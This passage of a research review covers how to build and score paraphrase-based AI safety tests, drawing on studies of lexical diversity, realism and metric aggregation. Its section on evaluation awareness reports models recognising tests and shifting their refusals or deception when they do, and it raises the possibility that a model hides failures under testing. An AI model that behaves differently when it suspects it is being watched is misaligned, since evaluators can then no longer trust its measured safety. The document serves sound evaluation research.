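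High cosine similarity is weak evidence that a paraphrase has kept the original meaning. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median cosine similarity between these answers was still 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts.

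Length distorts all of these measures. Putting "please tell me" in front of each example sentence lowers the type-token ratio from 0.65 to 0.55, because it adds nine words but only three distinct ones. Longer texts repeat common words, so they tend to score lower even if their vocabulary is rich. Guo and colleagues correct for this by always sampling 40,000 n-grams. Another correction averages the type-token ratio over a moving window of, say, 50 words, but a window that small misses phrases repeated in every text in a set.

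Self-BLEU also depends on the size of the set, since each added sentence gives the others one more chance of a match. The common version compares runs of up to four words, so it cannot properly score a three-word query. Length affects even embedding distance, because two answers of similar length tend to have more similar embeddings.

A paraphrase can have a rich vocabulary because it copied words from the seed prompt. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) compared rephrasings by LLaMA, which writes one token after another, with those by LLaDA, a diffusion model that fills in a whole text over several passes. LLaDA's rephrasings had the highest type-token ratio (0.834) but kept more of the original wording than LLaMA's did. Evaluators can guard against this problem by including the seed when they compute self-BLEU.

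### Is model text narrower than human text?

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary prose. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) examines the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles alongside versions written by six models. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues (2024) had collected these texts for an earlier study, in which they gave the models each article's headline and first three words. The 2025 paper compares the texts using a computer grammar of English that distinguishes nearly 300 kinds of phrase and some 44,000 dictionary entries. In equal samples, the journalists used 5,704 entries that the smallest LLaMA model did not, while the model used 2,519 that the journalists did not.

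Zamaraeva and colleagues also compared 12 individual journalists with the models. The journalists differed more from one another than from a model, and the models hardly differed from one another. They suggest that a model writes like an average of many people. If that holds for paraphrasing, twenty paraphrases from one model would resemble twenty attempts by one typical writer more than requests from twenty users.

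Those models dated from 2023 and had no instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, repeated the exercise with GPT-4o and five other newer, instruction-tuned models. They measured variety with the Shannon index,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the $i$-th type of construction or word. The index rises when a text uses more types and when it uses them more evenly. News writing by people had barely changed between 2023 and 2025, but the newer models were less diverse than the older ones in sentence structure and, especially, in types of word. Only 1–4% of their sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with 32% of the journalists'.

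It is unclear how much of this decline comes from instruction tuning, because the newer models were also mostly larger and received a different prompt. The older models continued the text, while the newer ones were told to write as a professional journalist and produce one paragraph of several sentences. Guo and colleagues isolated the effect of tuning better by having the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models write stories. The tuned versions had less syntactic and semantic diversity but more lexical diversity. The loss of syntactic variety therefore seems fairly well supported. The two lexical results are less contradictory than they seem, because Gude and colleagues counted grammatical classes of word (such as transitive verbs and proper nouns), while Guo and colleagues counted the words themselves.

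### Why some studies find the opposite

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites four studies in which models used a narrower vocabulary than people. But *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) found the reverse on all six of its measures. It compared 240 essays by people with different levels of education, half of them non-native speakers of English, with 120 essays by four ChatGPT models, all answering the same exam question. In a typical stretch of 50 words, people used 38 or 39 different words and the models used 41 to 45.

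This measure describes variety inside one essay, so it would give a high score to 30 copies of the same well-written text. Scores varied less between the models' essays, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.8 words, than between essays in the groups of people, where it was 1.6 to 2.1. This is consistent with the idea that models write like an average writer, but it only shows that each model essay had a similarly varied vocabulary, since two essays can have equal scores and few words in common.

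*emb-diversity* (2026), which presents a tool for measuring the diversity of a collection, gives more direct evidence. In samples of roughly 800 essays, the mean pairwise distance in meaning was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With an encoder trained to represent style, the distance was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. The model essays were as varied in content as the human essays but much more alike in style. Paraphrasing requires the opposite, since paraphrases should keep the same meaning and vary the wording.

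The choice of human writers matters too. Guo and colleagues found that models were less diverse than people on all three measures when writing stories, but more lexically and semantically diverse when continuing a dialogue. The dialogues came from a collection written for English learners, which uses everyday topics and simple words. Kendro and colleagues paid their participants a flat rate, and most groups wrote about 270 words for a task that asked for at least 250, so some participants may have hurried.

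Rewriting itself seems to reduce variety. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT. The rewritten texts stayed close to the originals in meaning, with 87% of cosine similarities above 0.95. But the variance in writing complexity from text to text fell by 21–50%, depending on the model and the collection. If a benchmark's seed prompts came from many authors, a paraphraser could similarly replace their different styles with its own.

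All of these studies either compare texts with different sources or authors, or examine single texts. A paraphrase test needs variety among several versions of one sentence, which a writer who sounds the same on every subject might still be able to produce.

### Paraphrases by models and by crowd workers

In the closest comparison, Cegin and colleagues repeated a crowdsourcing study with ChatGPT, and its paraphrases were more varied than the crowd workers'. They used three seed sentences for each of ten banking questions. After duplicates were removed, the two sets were of similar size, but ChatGPT's contained 1,218 different words and the workers' contained 946. They measured syntactic variety by tree edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into another's. The average distance between paraphrases of the same question was 19.0 for ChatGPT and 13.7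 for the workers.

These gaps probably overstate the model's advantage. ChatGPT's sentences were longer on average, and both scores rise with length because longer sentences have more words and bigger trees. The researchers had also set a strong penalty on reusing tokens, which makes each of the five paraphrases in a reply differ more from the previous ones. Some of the extra vocabulary came from odd phrasings like "Which area has an institution mainly dedicated to handling money matters?" The workers' low pay gave them little reason to do more than change a word or two. ChatGPT also produced more exact duplicates, about 10% of its output compared with 7% of the workers'.

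In a second condition of the study, the instructions banned "taboo words" that were overrepresented in earlier paraphrases. This increased the workers' vocabulary by 57% and ChatGPT's by 36%. It also made the workers' sentence structures more varied (13.7 to 15.5) but ChatGPT's slightly less varied (19.0 to 18.4). ChatGPT still used taboo words in 9% of its paraphrases when three were banned and in 17% when six were.

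Falcon-40B had the highest tree edit distance in the experiment, 25.9, under the taboo instruction. But 27% of its distinct paraphrases in this condition were invalid, and the score is based on the small set that remained. A high diversity score is therefore not evidence that a model paraphrases well.

A follow-up paper, *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2024), tested three techniques from crowdsourcing on five models and six datasets: taboo words, showing the model unusual earlier paraphrases as examples, and using those paraphrases as new seeds. Only taboo words helped consistently, increasing the number of different words by about 2–10% in all 30 combinations of model and dataset.

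Cegin, Pecher and colleagues report that the increases were not statistically significant and conclude that the models' vocabulary is already rich without encouragement. The gain still seems real, though modest, because all thirty comparisons showed an increase, which would be very unlikely by chance. If they ran the test separately on the five repetitions of each combination, a two-sided test could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold, because the lowest possible p-value with five pairs is 0.0625. Each dataset also included a first round of paraphrases written without taboo words, which diluted the effect.

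### Repetition within and across models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82. Some models shared whole phrases. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description.

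Schaeffer and colleagues show that these figures are less striking than they look. Among pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, 20–32% have a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues report 61.2% for pairs of answers from the same model, under a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is roughly two to three times the rate for different ideas, but a good part of the similarity comes from answering the same question. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from crowd workers but dropped it because they suspected that models had written most of the answers.

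For paraphrases, a high similarity in meaning is desirable anyway. The more relevant finding is how often a model returns to its favourite choice. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the rest of the variety came from many rare alternatives. Suppose a paraphraser has a favourite sentence frame that it uses 80% of the time. If the evaluator makes five separate requests for one paraphrase each, then

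$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33,$$

so about a third of the seeds would get five paraphrases in the same frame. Asking for all five in one reply should help, because the model can then avoid what it has already written.

### Ways to get more variety

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to try to get more varied paraphrases, but it mostly changes vocabulary. Guo and colleagues found that it increased lexical diversity in stories with little loss of relevance. Semantic diversity showed no consistent trend, and syntactic diversity fell for two of the six models and fluctuated for the others. An evaluator who wants new sentence structures will have to ask the model for them.

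General encouragement has had mixed results. Guo and colleagues found that adding "be as creative as possible" to the instruction made almost no difference. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt, and all five increased the diversity of the embeddings. The most effective, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised the effective rank (roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers vary) from 17.4 to 28.9 for the average model. The results probably differ partly because Guo and colleagues compared stories written for different prompts, while Schaeffer and colleagues compared repeated answers to the same prompt, which is closer to paraphrasing.

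The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly under the poet prompt (3.34 to 3.99). This suits a paraphrase test, which needs more variety without more ideas. However, under the strongest rewordings, the share of answers that the labelling model could not assign to any idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. In a paraphrase set, the equivalent could be requests whose meaning has become unclear.

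*Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of personas and syntax instructions, because it holds the intended meaning fixed. Six models wrote queries from structured searches on a British car-sales site, which specified details such as a make, a maximum price and a search radius. Each model had its own set of searches and used the same set under nine kinds of prompt. The plain prompt asked for a faithful query. Others added personality traits (such as politeness or hesitancy), suggested adjectives, or specified a form such as a question, a command or a string of keywords. The table gives self-BLEU with runs of up to four words, where lower values mean more variety. Comparisons along a row are safer than comparisons down a column, because the searches differ between models.

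| Model writing the queries | Plain | Personality | Syntax | Personality, adjectives and syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.591 | 0.610 | 0.440 | 0.368 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.582 | 0.547 | 0.469 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.606 | 0.580 | 0.587 | 0.585 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.662 | 0.658 | 0.649 | 0.654 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 0.582 | 0.626 | 0.620 | 0.623 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.524 | 0.641 | 0.645 | 0.645 |
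| Average | 0.591 | 0.610 | 0.568 | 0.550 |

The effect of combining all three instructions varied by model. Gemini and Claude improved a great deal, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek barely changed, and Hunyuan and Qwen became more repetitive. The average improved moderately, but without Gemini and Claude it would have worsened from 0.594 with the plain prompt to 0.627. Evaluators therefore need to measure the effect on the model they plan to use, since an instruction that works for one paraphraser may do nothing, or do harm, with another.

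The choice of measure also matters. In equal samples of 100,000 tokens, the personality prompt increased the number of different words from 1,799 to 2,582 but slightly worsened average self-BLEU. Syntax instructions barely changed the vocabulary (1,858 words) but improved self-BLEU. It appears that the personality prompt put new words into familiar patterns, while the syntax instructions changed the patterns, so a paraphraser probably needs both kinds of instruction.

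Syntax instructions also made some queries less faithful. Ventirozos and colleagues trained several small models to turn queries back into structured searches, then examined the 927 test queries that all of them got wrong. Three judge models labelled 37% of these as unfaithful to the original search, most often because a constraint was missing. The share was 43% for queries written as noun phrases and 42% for keyword strings, but 26% for noun phrases that kept their prepositions. These were the hardest cases, so the overall error rates must be much lower. Compressed queries are less faithful because they drop words such as "under" and "within", which show that a price is a limit.

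A safety prompt can lose its meaning in the same way. "Cleaning products never mix" still roughly conveys the seed question, but "cleaning products mix" does not. Personas can also add content. When Gemini was given a description of a typical resident of an area, it sometimes added that person's town to a query that had no location. If a persona led the paraphraser to mention being a chemist, that would add a pretext to the request.

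AUGMENT's named types of change give the evaluator more control, since each set can be required to include, say, one formal version and one change of voice. But the paraphrasers got changes of voice, which alter structure the most, wrong most often.

Using several paraphrasers should widen the vocabulary, though four are unlikely to give four times the variety of one. Zamaraeva and colleagues pooled text from six models and took a sample the same size as the journalists' text. The sample contained 2,398 dictionary entries that the journalists' text lacked, while the journalists' text contained 1,721 that the sample lacked. Each model on its own had fallen well short of the journalists. Pooling did not make the grammar more like that of a group of people, because the models resembled one another so closely. The shared phrases that Jiang and colleagues found in the output of different companies'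 models are further evidence of this similarity.

Instead of hoping that a prompt produces variety, an evaluator can generate too many candidates and select for it. Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, do this for requests to AI assistants that operate software tools. If $E$ is the set so far and $\tilde{D}$ is a diversity measure, a new candidate $c$ is worth

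$$D(c; E) = \tilde{D}(E \cup \{c\}) - \tilde{D}(E).$$

The method discards invalid candidates, ranks the rest on lexical, syntactic and semantic measures, and keeps the ones that add the most diversity. It then gives the model its candidates' scores and prompts it for better ones. The resulting 1,793 examples were more diverse on most measures than two established datasets, including a model-paraphrased version of one, and were about as accurate.

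To use this for paraphrases, the evaluator would have to leave out the semantic measure, because it would favour candidates whose meaning has drifted. Even then, selection favours unusual candidates, and paraphrases that change the request are often unusual. Suppose that, on average, 1.5 of the 25 candidates per seed (6%) have drifted but passed the filter. If these always rank among the five most distinctive, drifted paraphrases make up 30% of the final set. Although this is a worst case, it is a good reason to check meaning again after selection, when there are only five candidates per seed to read.

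## Whether the paraphrases resemble what people write

A set of paraphrases can be varied and still contain nothing that a person would type. A paraphraser could turn the question about cleaning products into a legal notice, a line of Victorian prose and a memo from a safety officer. These would score well on lexical and syntactic diversity because they share few words and little sentence structure, but a user is more likely to type "what cant i mix when cleaning".

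Realism is closeness to the prompts that real users send. For one seed $s$, it means closeness to $P(w \mid s)$, the distribution of real users' wordings. The paraphraser has its own distribution, $Q(w \mid s)$, and it can miss the real one in two ways. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, call these low precision (producing things that people rarely do) and low recall (failing to produce things that people often do). They measure low recall with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

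$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)},$$

which is large when common real behaviour is rare in the simulation. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives the measure of low precision.

Low recall is harder to repair. Suppose a target model gives unsafe answers to 2% of polished prompts and 8% of terse ones, and 60% of real users write tersely. If only 10% of the paraphrases are terse, the measured unsafe rate is 2.6%, while the rate in real use is 5.6%. An evaluator who knows the real proportions can correct this by giving the terse prompts more weight, but only if the set contains some.

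### Synthetic queries against real ones

Researchers who build search systems have made some of the most direct comparisons. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, studied a chatbot that finds answers in a university faculty's web pages and documents. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from those documents, and 89 students supplied 322 questions they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' questions. One generated question was a full sentence about which administrative conditions apply to registering for the next semester. The students' questions included "Session end date?" and "Timetable?".

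The students' questions also clustered on a few subjects. Only 165 of them had an answer on a fixed page, and a quarter of those were about the academic calendar. The three most requested pages accounted for 44.4% of these questions, compared with 15.1% for the top three pages in the synthetic set.

Kucia and Gawlik then tested three versions of the search system. The right page was among the top five results for 82–90% of the synthetic questions, but for only 53–55% of the students' questions. Always returning the five most popular pages would have scored 54.5%. The synthetic questions were also misleading about which version was better. Adding keyword matching to one version raised its score by almost five points on synthetic questions, but on real questions it made the results slightly worse and the search took 1.7 times as long.

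The drop in accuracy remained after controlling for subject. But it still reflects differences in content as well as wording, because the generator wrote each question from a page that contained the answer, while the students wrote theirs by recalling something they had needed to know. The students were also answering a survey, so their questions may differ from what they would type into a chatbot.

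*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) examined a public test collection with 51 queries written by humans, 18 by GPT-4 and 13 by T5, an older Google model. The human queries were again shorter, and search systems generally scored higher on the synthetic ones. With human judges, and after adjusting for query length and difficulty, systems scored 0.059 higher on GPT-4's queries, on a standard ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1. Length therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole advantage. But the result is less certain than its p-value suggests, because there were only 18 GPT-4 queries and the statistical model accounted for differences between systems but not for other differences between individual queries. The order of the systems changed less than their scores did.

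Mehri and colleagues compared whole conversations by real and simulated users. They extracted each user's goal from 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs, and had each of 24 simulators play users with those goals. A model described the user's behaviour in every conversation. The researchers then grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. Their main measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.411 on writing (UserLM-8b). UserLM-8b, a small model, had an advantage because it was trained on WildChat. A simple classifier given the descriptions could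 tell real from simulated users at least 90.9% of the time.

The simulators matched real users fairly well in what they requested and the background they gave, but less well in style. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced terse, businesslike messages on coding tasks, and it added thanks, greetings and enthusiasm that real users mostly left out. Paraphrases may therefore also differ from what people write, because paraphrasing keeps the request fixed and varies the style.

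### What carries over to safety prompts

The excess length and politeness probably carry over to paraphrases, since they appear across different models and tasks. Paraphrases also tend to be long and tidy when the seed is. Some safeguards make this worse. For example, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* requires a paraphrase to stay within a factor of two of the seed's length, which would prohibit a cut from 15.7 words to 6.8.

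The clustering of subjects concerns the choice of seeds, not the paraphrasing. The direction of the score change in the search studies may not carry over to safety tests either. Short queries give a search engine less to match, so its accuracy falls. A model might answer a terse harmful request because it has fewer alarming words, or refuse it because it has no innocent context, and the search studies don't indicate which is more likely.

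These studies also didn't sample people seeking harmful content. Unlike students looking for a timetable, such people may have reason to hide what they want. They may use jargon, break the request into pieces or add a cover story, and their prompts could well be longer than average. An evaluator would need real harmful prompts, for instance from a provider's own logs, to check this.

### The trouble with perplexity filters

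Some evaluators use perplexity to test realism. AUGMENT, for example, rejects paraphrases that are much less predictable than the seed. This removes garbled text, but it also removes the spelling mistakes, slang and fragments that real users type.

Short prompts are at a particular disadvantage because the first token, which has no context, is hard to predict and makes up a larger share of their average. If the first token has a log-probability of −9 and each later one −3, a 15-token prompt has a perplexity of $e^{51/15} \approx 30$, while a three-token prompt has $e^{15/3} \approx 148$. A cut-off of 100 would discard the short prompt even though its wording is no more unusual.

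Arora, Karimi and Flek (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors*, show how much the result depends on which model computes perplexity. They used Llama 2 13B to reword 1,954 short social situations, each followed by a multiple-choice question, in the styles of different genders and age groups. They then measured perplexity with Llama 2 and the older GPT-2, and tested Llama 2 and Mistral 7B on the questions without worked examples.

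| Style | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, Llama 2 | Accuracy, Llama 2 | Accuracy, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.6 | 46.9 | 57.9% | 66.4% |
| Male | 94.5 | 27.2 | 57.6% | 64.3% |
| Female | 79.2 | 24.6 | 56.8% | 63.8% |
| Gender-ambiguous | 119.2 | 33.9 | 56.2% | 64.4% |
| Under 20 | 124.7 | 27.0 | 54.6% | 64.0% |
| 20 to 60 | 78.6 | 18.8 | 57.7% | 65.5% |
| Over 60 | 79.6 | 20.6 | 56.8% | 65.5% |

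Every rewritten set had higher perplexity than the original under GPT-2, but lower perplexity under Llama 2, which had written the paraphrases. An evaluator who used Llama 2 to filter out high-perplexity prompts would therefore tend to discard human wording first. Filtering with GPT-2 would remove the most prompts from the under-20 style, on which Llama 2 made the most mistakes. This would make Llama 2 look less sensitive to wording than it is.

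A safer method is to compute the perplexity of a sample of real prompts of similar length and aim for paraphrases with the same spread. Unlike an upper limit on perplexity, this would also catch a set of paraphrases that is too predictable.

### Dialect, errors and demographic styles

Asking for the style of a particular group can add the missing variety, but the paraphrases may not resemble how that group writes. Arora and colleagues checked their paraphrases with a word list that predicts an author's gender from social media posts. The "female" version scored as more female than the "male" version in 72% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When they described male and female styles to the paraphraser in detail, the figure fell to 64%.

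The effect on accuracy was small. The fairest comparison is between two rewritten sets, since rewording may itself lower accuracy. Llama 2 scored 3.1 points lower on the under-20 style than on the middle-aged one, and Mistral scored 1.5 points lower. Both styles are a model's imitations of how people of those ages write, so the differences could be larger or smaller with real writers.

Models may also exaggerate the differences between groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four models answer survey questions as people with given demographics, then compared the answers with real surveys. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The larger models were no better. This is only indirect evidence, since the study measured opinions rather than writing style,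 but a paraphraser asked to write like a teenager could easily make the same mistake and put slang in every sentence.

Paraphrases in a dialect can also read as imitations, even when they pass a grammar check for that dialect. African American English, for example, allows speakers to drop "are" in some places, but most speakers don't drop it every time, so a prompt that always does is more consistent than their speech. Ratings from speakers of the dialect would be a better test of this than a perplexity score.

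Spelling errors are easier to add with a program than with a paraphraser, which tends to correct them. But random letter swaps imitate phone typing poorly, so evaluators can copy error patterns from real logs instead. The same logs can supply terse prompts as style examples. Two findings by Mehri and colleagues may also help. Mixing simulators with different habits often reduced the gap, and in a preliminary test on writing, a base model (one not trained as an assistant) was closer to real users than its assistant version.

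### Whether wording gives a test away

Unrealistic prompts could also distort a score because a target that recognises a prompt as a test may behave differently than it would with a real user. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and polished model-written prose could plausibly trigger it.

Recent models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of 746 test and real transcripts. Their AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. One candidate question was whether the conversation had "spontaneous phrasing, informal tone, or reactive follow-ups", and the selection procedure chose it for four of the six models examined. Style therefore seems to give some indication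 of whether a transcript is a test, but the transcripts also differed in subject, length and format, so this result does not isolate the effect of style.

Models rarely say that they suspect a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that six open models distinguished real prompts from benchmark prompts internally, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty benchmark gave no sign of this. Models can voice suspicion much more often in other settings. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which voiced awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced suspicion so often.

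#### What awareness does to behaviour

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) give the clearest figures on harmful requests in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*. They sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they provoked the most suspicion. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning did not mention a test, 42.6% when it mentioned a test of its abilities and 79.8% when it mentioned a test of its safety.

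This difference may arise partly because the more alarming prompts cause both suspicion and refusal. To check, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted sentences into reasoning that had shown no suspicion. The refusal rate was 21.9 points higher with a sentence about testing the ability to refuse than with one about testing the ability to follow complex instructions. But Jonnalagadda (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding or removing such sentences had little effect on open models.

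Researchers can also change the model's internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test of this kind from the Sonnet 4.5 system card. Suppressing internal features linked to "fake or suspicious content" reduced how much the model voiced awareness of being tested and increased misaligned behaviour. This looks like good evidence that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, but the intervention may also have weakened its safety behaviour directly.

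*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of overlap in another model, QwQ-32B. When the neurons most associated with the model's remarks about being tested were held at their usual values, those remarks nearly disappeared and refusals also fell. The loss of the remarks accounted for only 4–10% of the fall in refusals, while about half came from a refusal signal that the same neurons carried.

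Knowing that it is being tested doesn't necessarily make a model more cautious. Abdelnabi and Salem point out in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if the consequences don't seem real.

#### Tests that change the wording

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) comes closest to testing whether polished wording affects how often prompts are detected as tests. Devbunova trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations, to separate benchmark questions from real chat prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the chat prompts. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as tests when they had a benchmark format such as multiple choice, but almost none when they kept their free form and only the tone became formal and academic. It also labelled none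 of the harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench as tests.

This is weak evidence against the idea that polished prose gives a test away. The probe was trained on examples that could be classified almost perfectly by format alone, so using tone would barely have improved its accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model by current standards. When Li and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro directly, it classified transcripts from StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, as tests at least 90% of the time on every question they used. The bluntness of the requests may give these prompts away, and a faithful paraphrase has to keep the request. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that when models act as agents, their awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was.

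*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) is the closest experiment on how realistic rewording affects a model's behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of each of 371 role-play prompts, and the researchers kept the version that a probe scored as most like real use. With these rewrites, deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 percentage points across six target models, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13 points.

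The rewriting changed more than the wording. One original prompt casts the model as an employee who wants to avoid blame for a missed deadline, and a manager asks what happened. In the rewrite, a user who missed the deadline asks what to tell the manager. Claude Opus 4.1 played the lying employee in the first case and advised honesty in the second, which is a reasonable response to two different tasks. The probe scores also suggest that the change in task mattered. Only 26% of the rewritten prompts passed the threshold for real use, up from 15%, a small shift compared with the large change in behaviour. Xiong and colleagues also tried random rewrites, which barely changed the probe scores, but they report no behavioural results for them.

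*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models and longer tests. In its audits, one model invents a scenario and plays the user and the environment, while the model being tested, the target, acts. The method drafts several versions of each step, revises them using the target's feedback and keeps the one that looks most like real use. The researchers then asked the target whether the audit or a real conversation was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the audit 26% of the time, up from 10%, and GPT-5.5 picked it 6% of the time, up from 1%. If the target could not tell audits from real use, it would pick the audit 50% of the time.

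More realistic audits drew more concerning behaviour from Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but less from GPT-5.5. The content had again changed, with harmful requests becoming subtler and more gradual. GPT-5.5 had been the model most likely to follow the blunt requests.

None of these experiments keeps a harmful request and its format fixed, varies only how polished the wording is, and measures both recognition and refusal, so the effect of polish on a safety score is unknown. As a rough estimate, suppose polished wording raised the share of answers in which the target suspects a safety test from 10% to 20%, and suspicion raised refusals by the full 45 points in Zhuang and Aranguri's data. The refusal rate would then rise by 4.5 points. This is probably an overestimate, because their prompts were unusually suspicious and part of the 45 points is not caused by awareness. But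 even a much smaller shift would matter for a target that gives unsafe answers to 5% of prompts.

The missing comparison would take little effort. An evaluator could collect human and model wordings of the same requests, match them for length, and compare how often the target model refuses each set and how often it labels the prompts as tests.

### When realism matters less

Realism matters most when the evaluator wants to estimate how often failures occur in use, and much less when the aim is to find any failure at all. If a strangely worded prompt gets past the model's safeguards, that is still a failure, and an attacker can copy the prompt as easily as a natural one.

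Ahlqvist and colleagues found a trade-off between making audits realistic and finding misbehaviour. Using about the same amount of computing, they either made each step of an audit more realistic or let the audit run for 235 turns instead of 30, with several attempts at the scenario. The worst of the longer attempts showed more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits but looked less like real use. They recommend the longer search for finding as much misbehaviour as possible, since current models rarely seem to game the tests. If a model did hide its failures when it suspected a test, an unrealistic search would miss them.

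Realistic wording matters most in tests for needless refusals. Almost any target will refuse some contorted version of a harmless question, and one such refusal is little evidence of what users experience. The tests need to measure how often the target refuses wordings that people really send, so an evaluator with only a small budget for human-written prompts should probably spend it on these tests.

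## What the target's answers to paraphrases can show

Suppose two target models each answer 100 harmful requests in five wordings. The first answers ten requests unsafely in every wording and always refuses the other 90. The second answers 50 requests unsafely, but each in only one wording. Both models answer 10% of the prompts unsafely, yet a user who tries every wording gets harmful help on ten requests from the first model and 50 from the second. The evaluator has to choose which rate to report, then find out how much of it comes from wording and how much from chance or the judge's errors.

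### Four rates from the same verdicts

Let $y_{sj}$ be 1 if the target's answer to wording $j$ of seed $s$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. There are $N$ seeds with $m$ wordings each, counting the seed prompt itself.

| Rate | Formula | What an evaluator can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rate | $\frac{1}{Nm}\sum_s\sum_j y_{sj}$ | Estimating how often ordinary use ends in an unsafe answer |
| Worst single wording | $\max_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_s y_{sj}$ | Finding a style that weakens the target across many requests |
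| Union rate | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_s \max_j y_{sj}$ | Counting the requests that get through for someone who tries every wording |
| Label-flip rate | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_s (\max_j y_{sj} - \min_j y_{sj})$ | Counting the requests on which the verdict depends on the wording |

The mean rate is a fair estimate of ordinary risk only if the wordings resemble what users write. The rate for the worst single wording makes sense only if wording $j$ is the same kind of change for every seed, such as the formal version. When a paraphraser rewrites freely, the third paraphrase need not be the same kind of change from one seed to the next, so the evaluator should leave this rate out. The label-flip rate equals the union rate minus the share of seeds that are unsafe in every wording. In the example, it is 0% for the first model and 50% for the second.

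Faghih and colleagues use matching measures for questions with right and wrong answers. Strict accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording, expected accuracy is the average accuracy over wordings, and "any" accuracy is the share it answers correctly in at least one wording. If a safe answer counts as correct, strict accuracy is 100% minus the union rate, and expected accuracy is 100% minus the mean rate. The label-flip rate is "any" accuracy minus strict accuracy.

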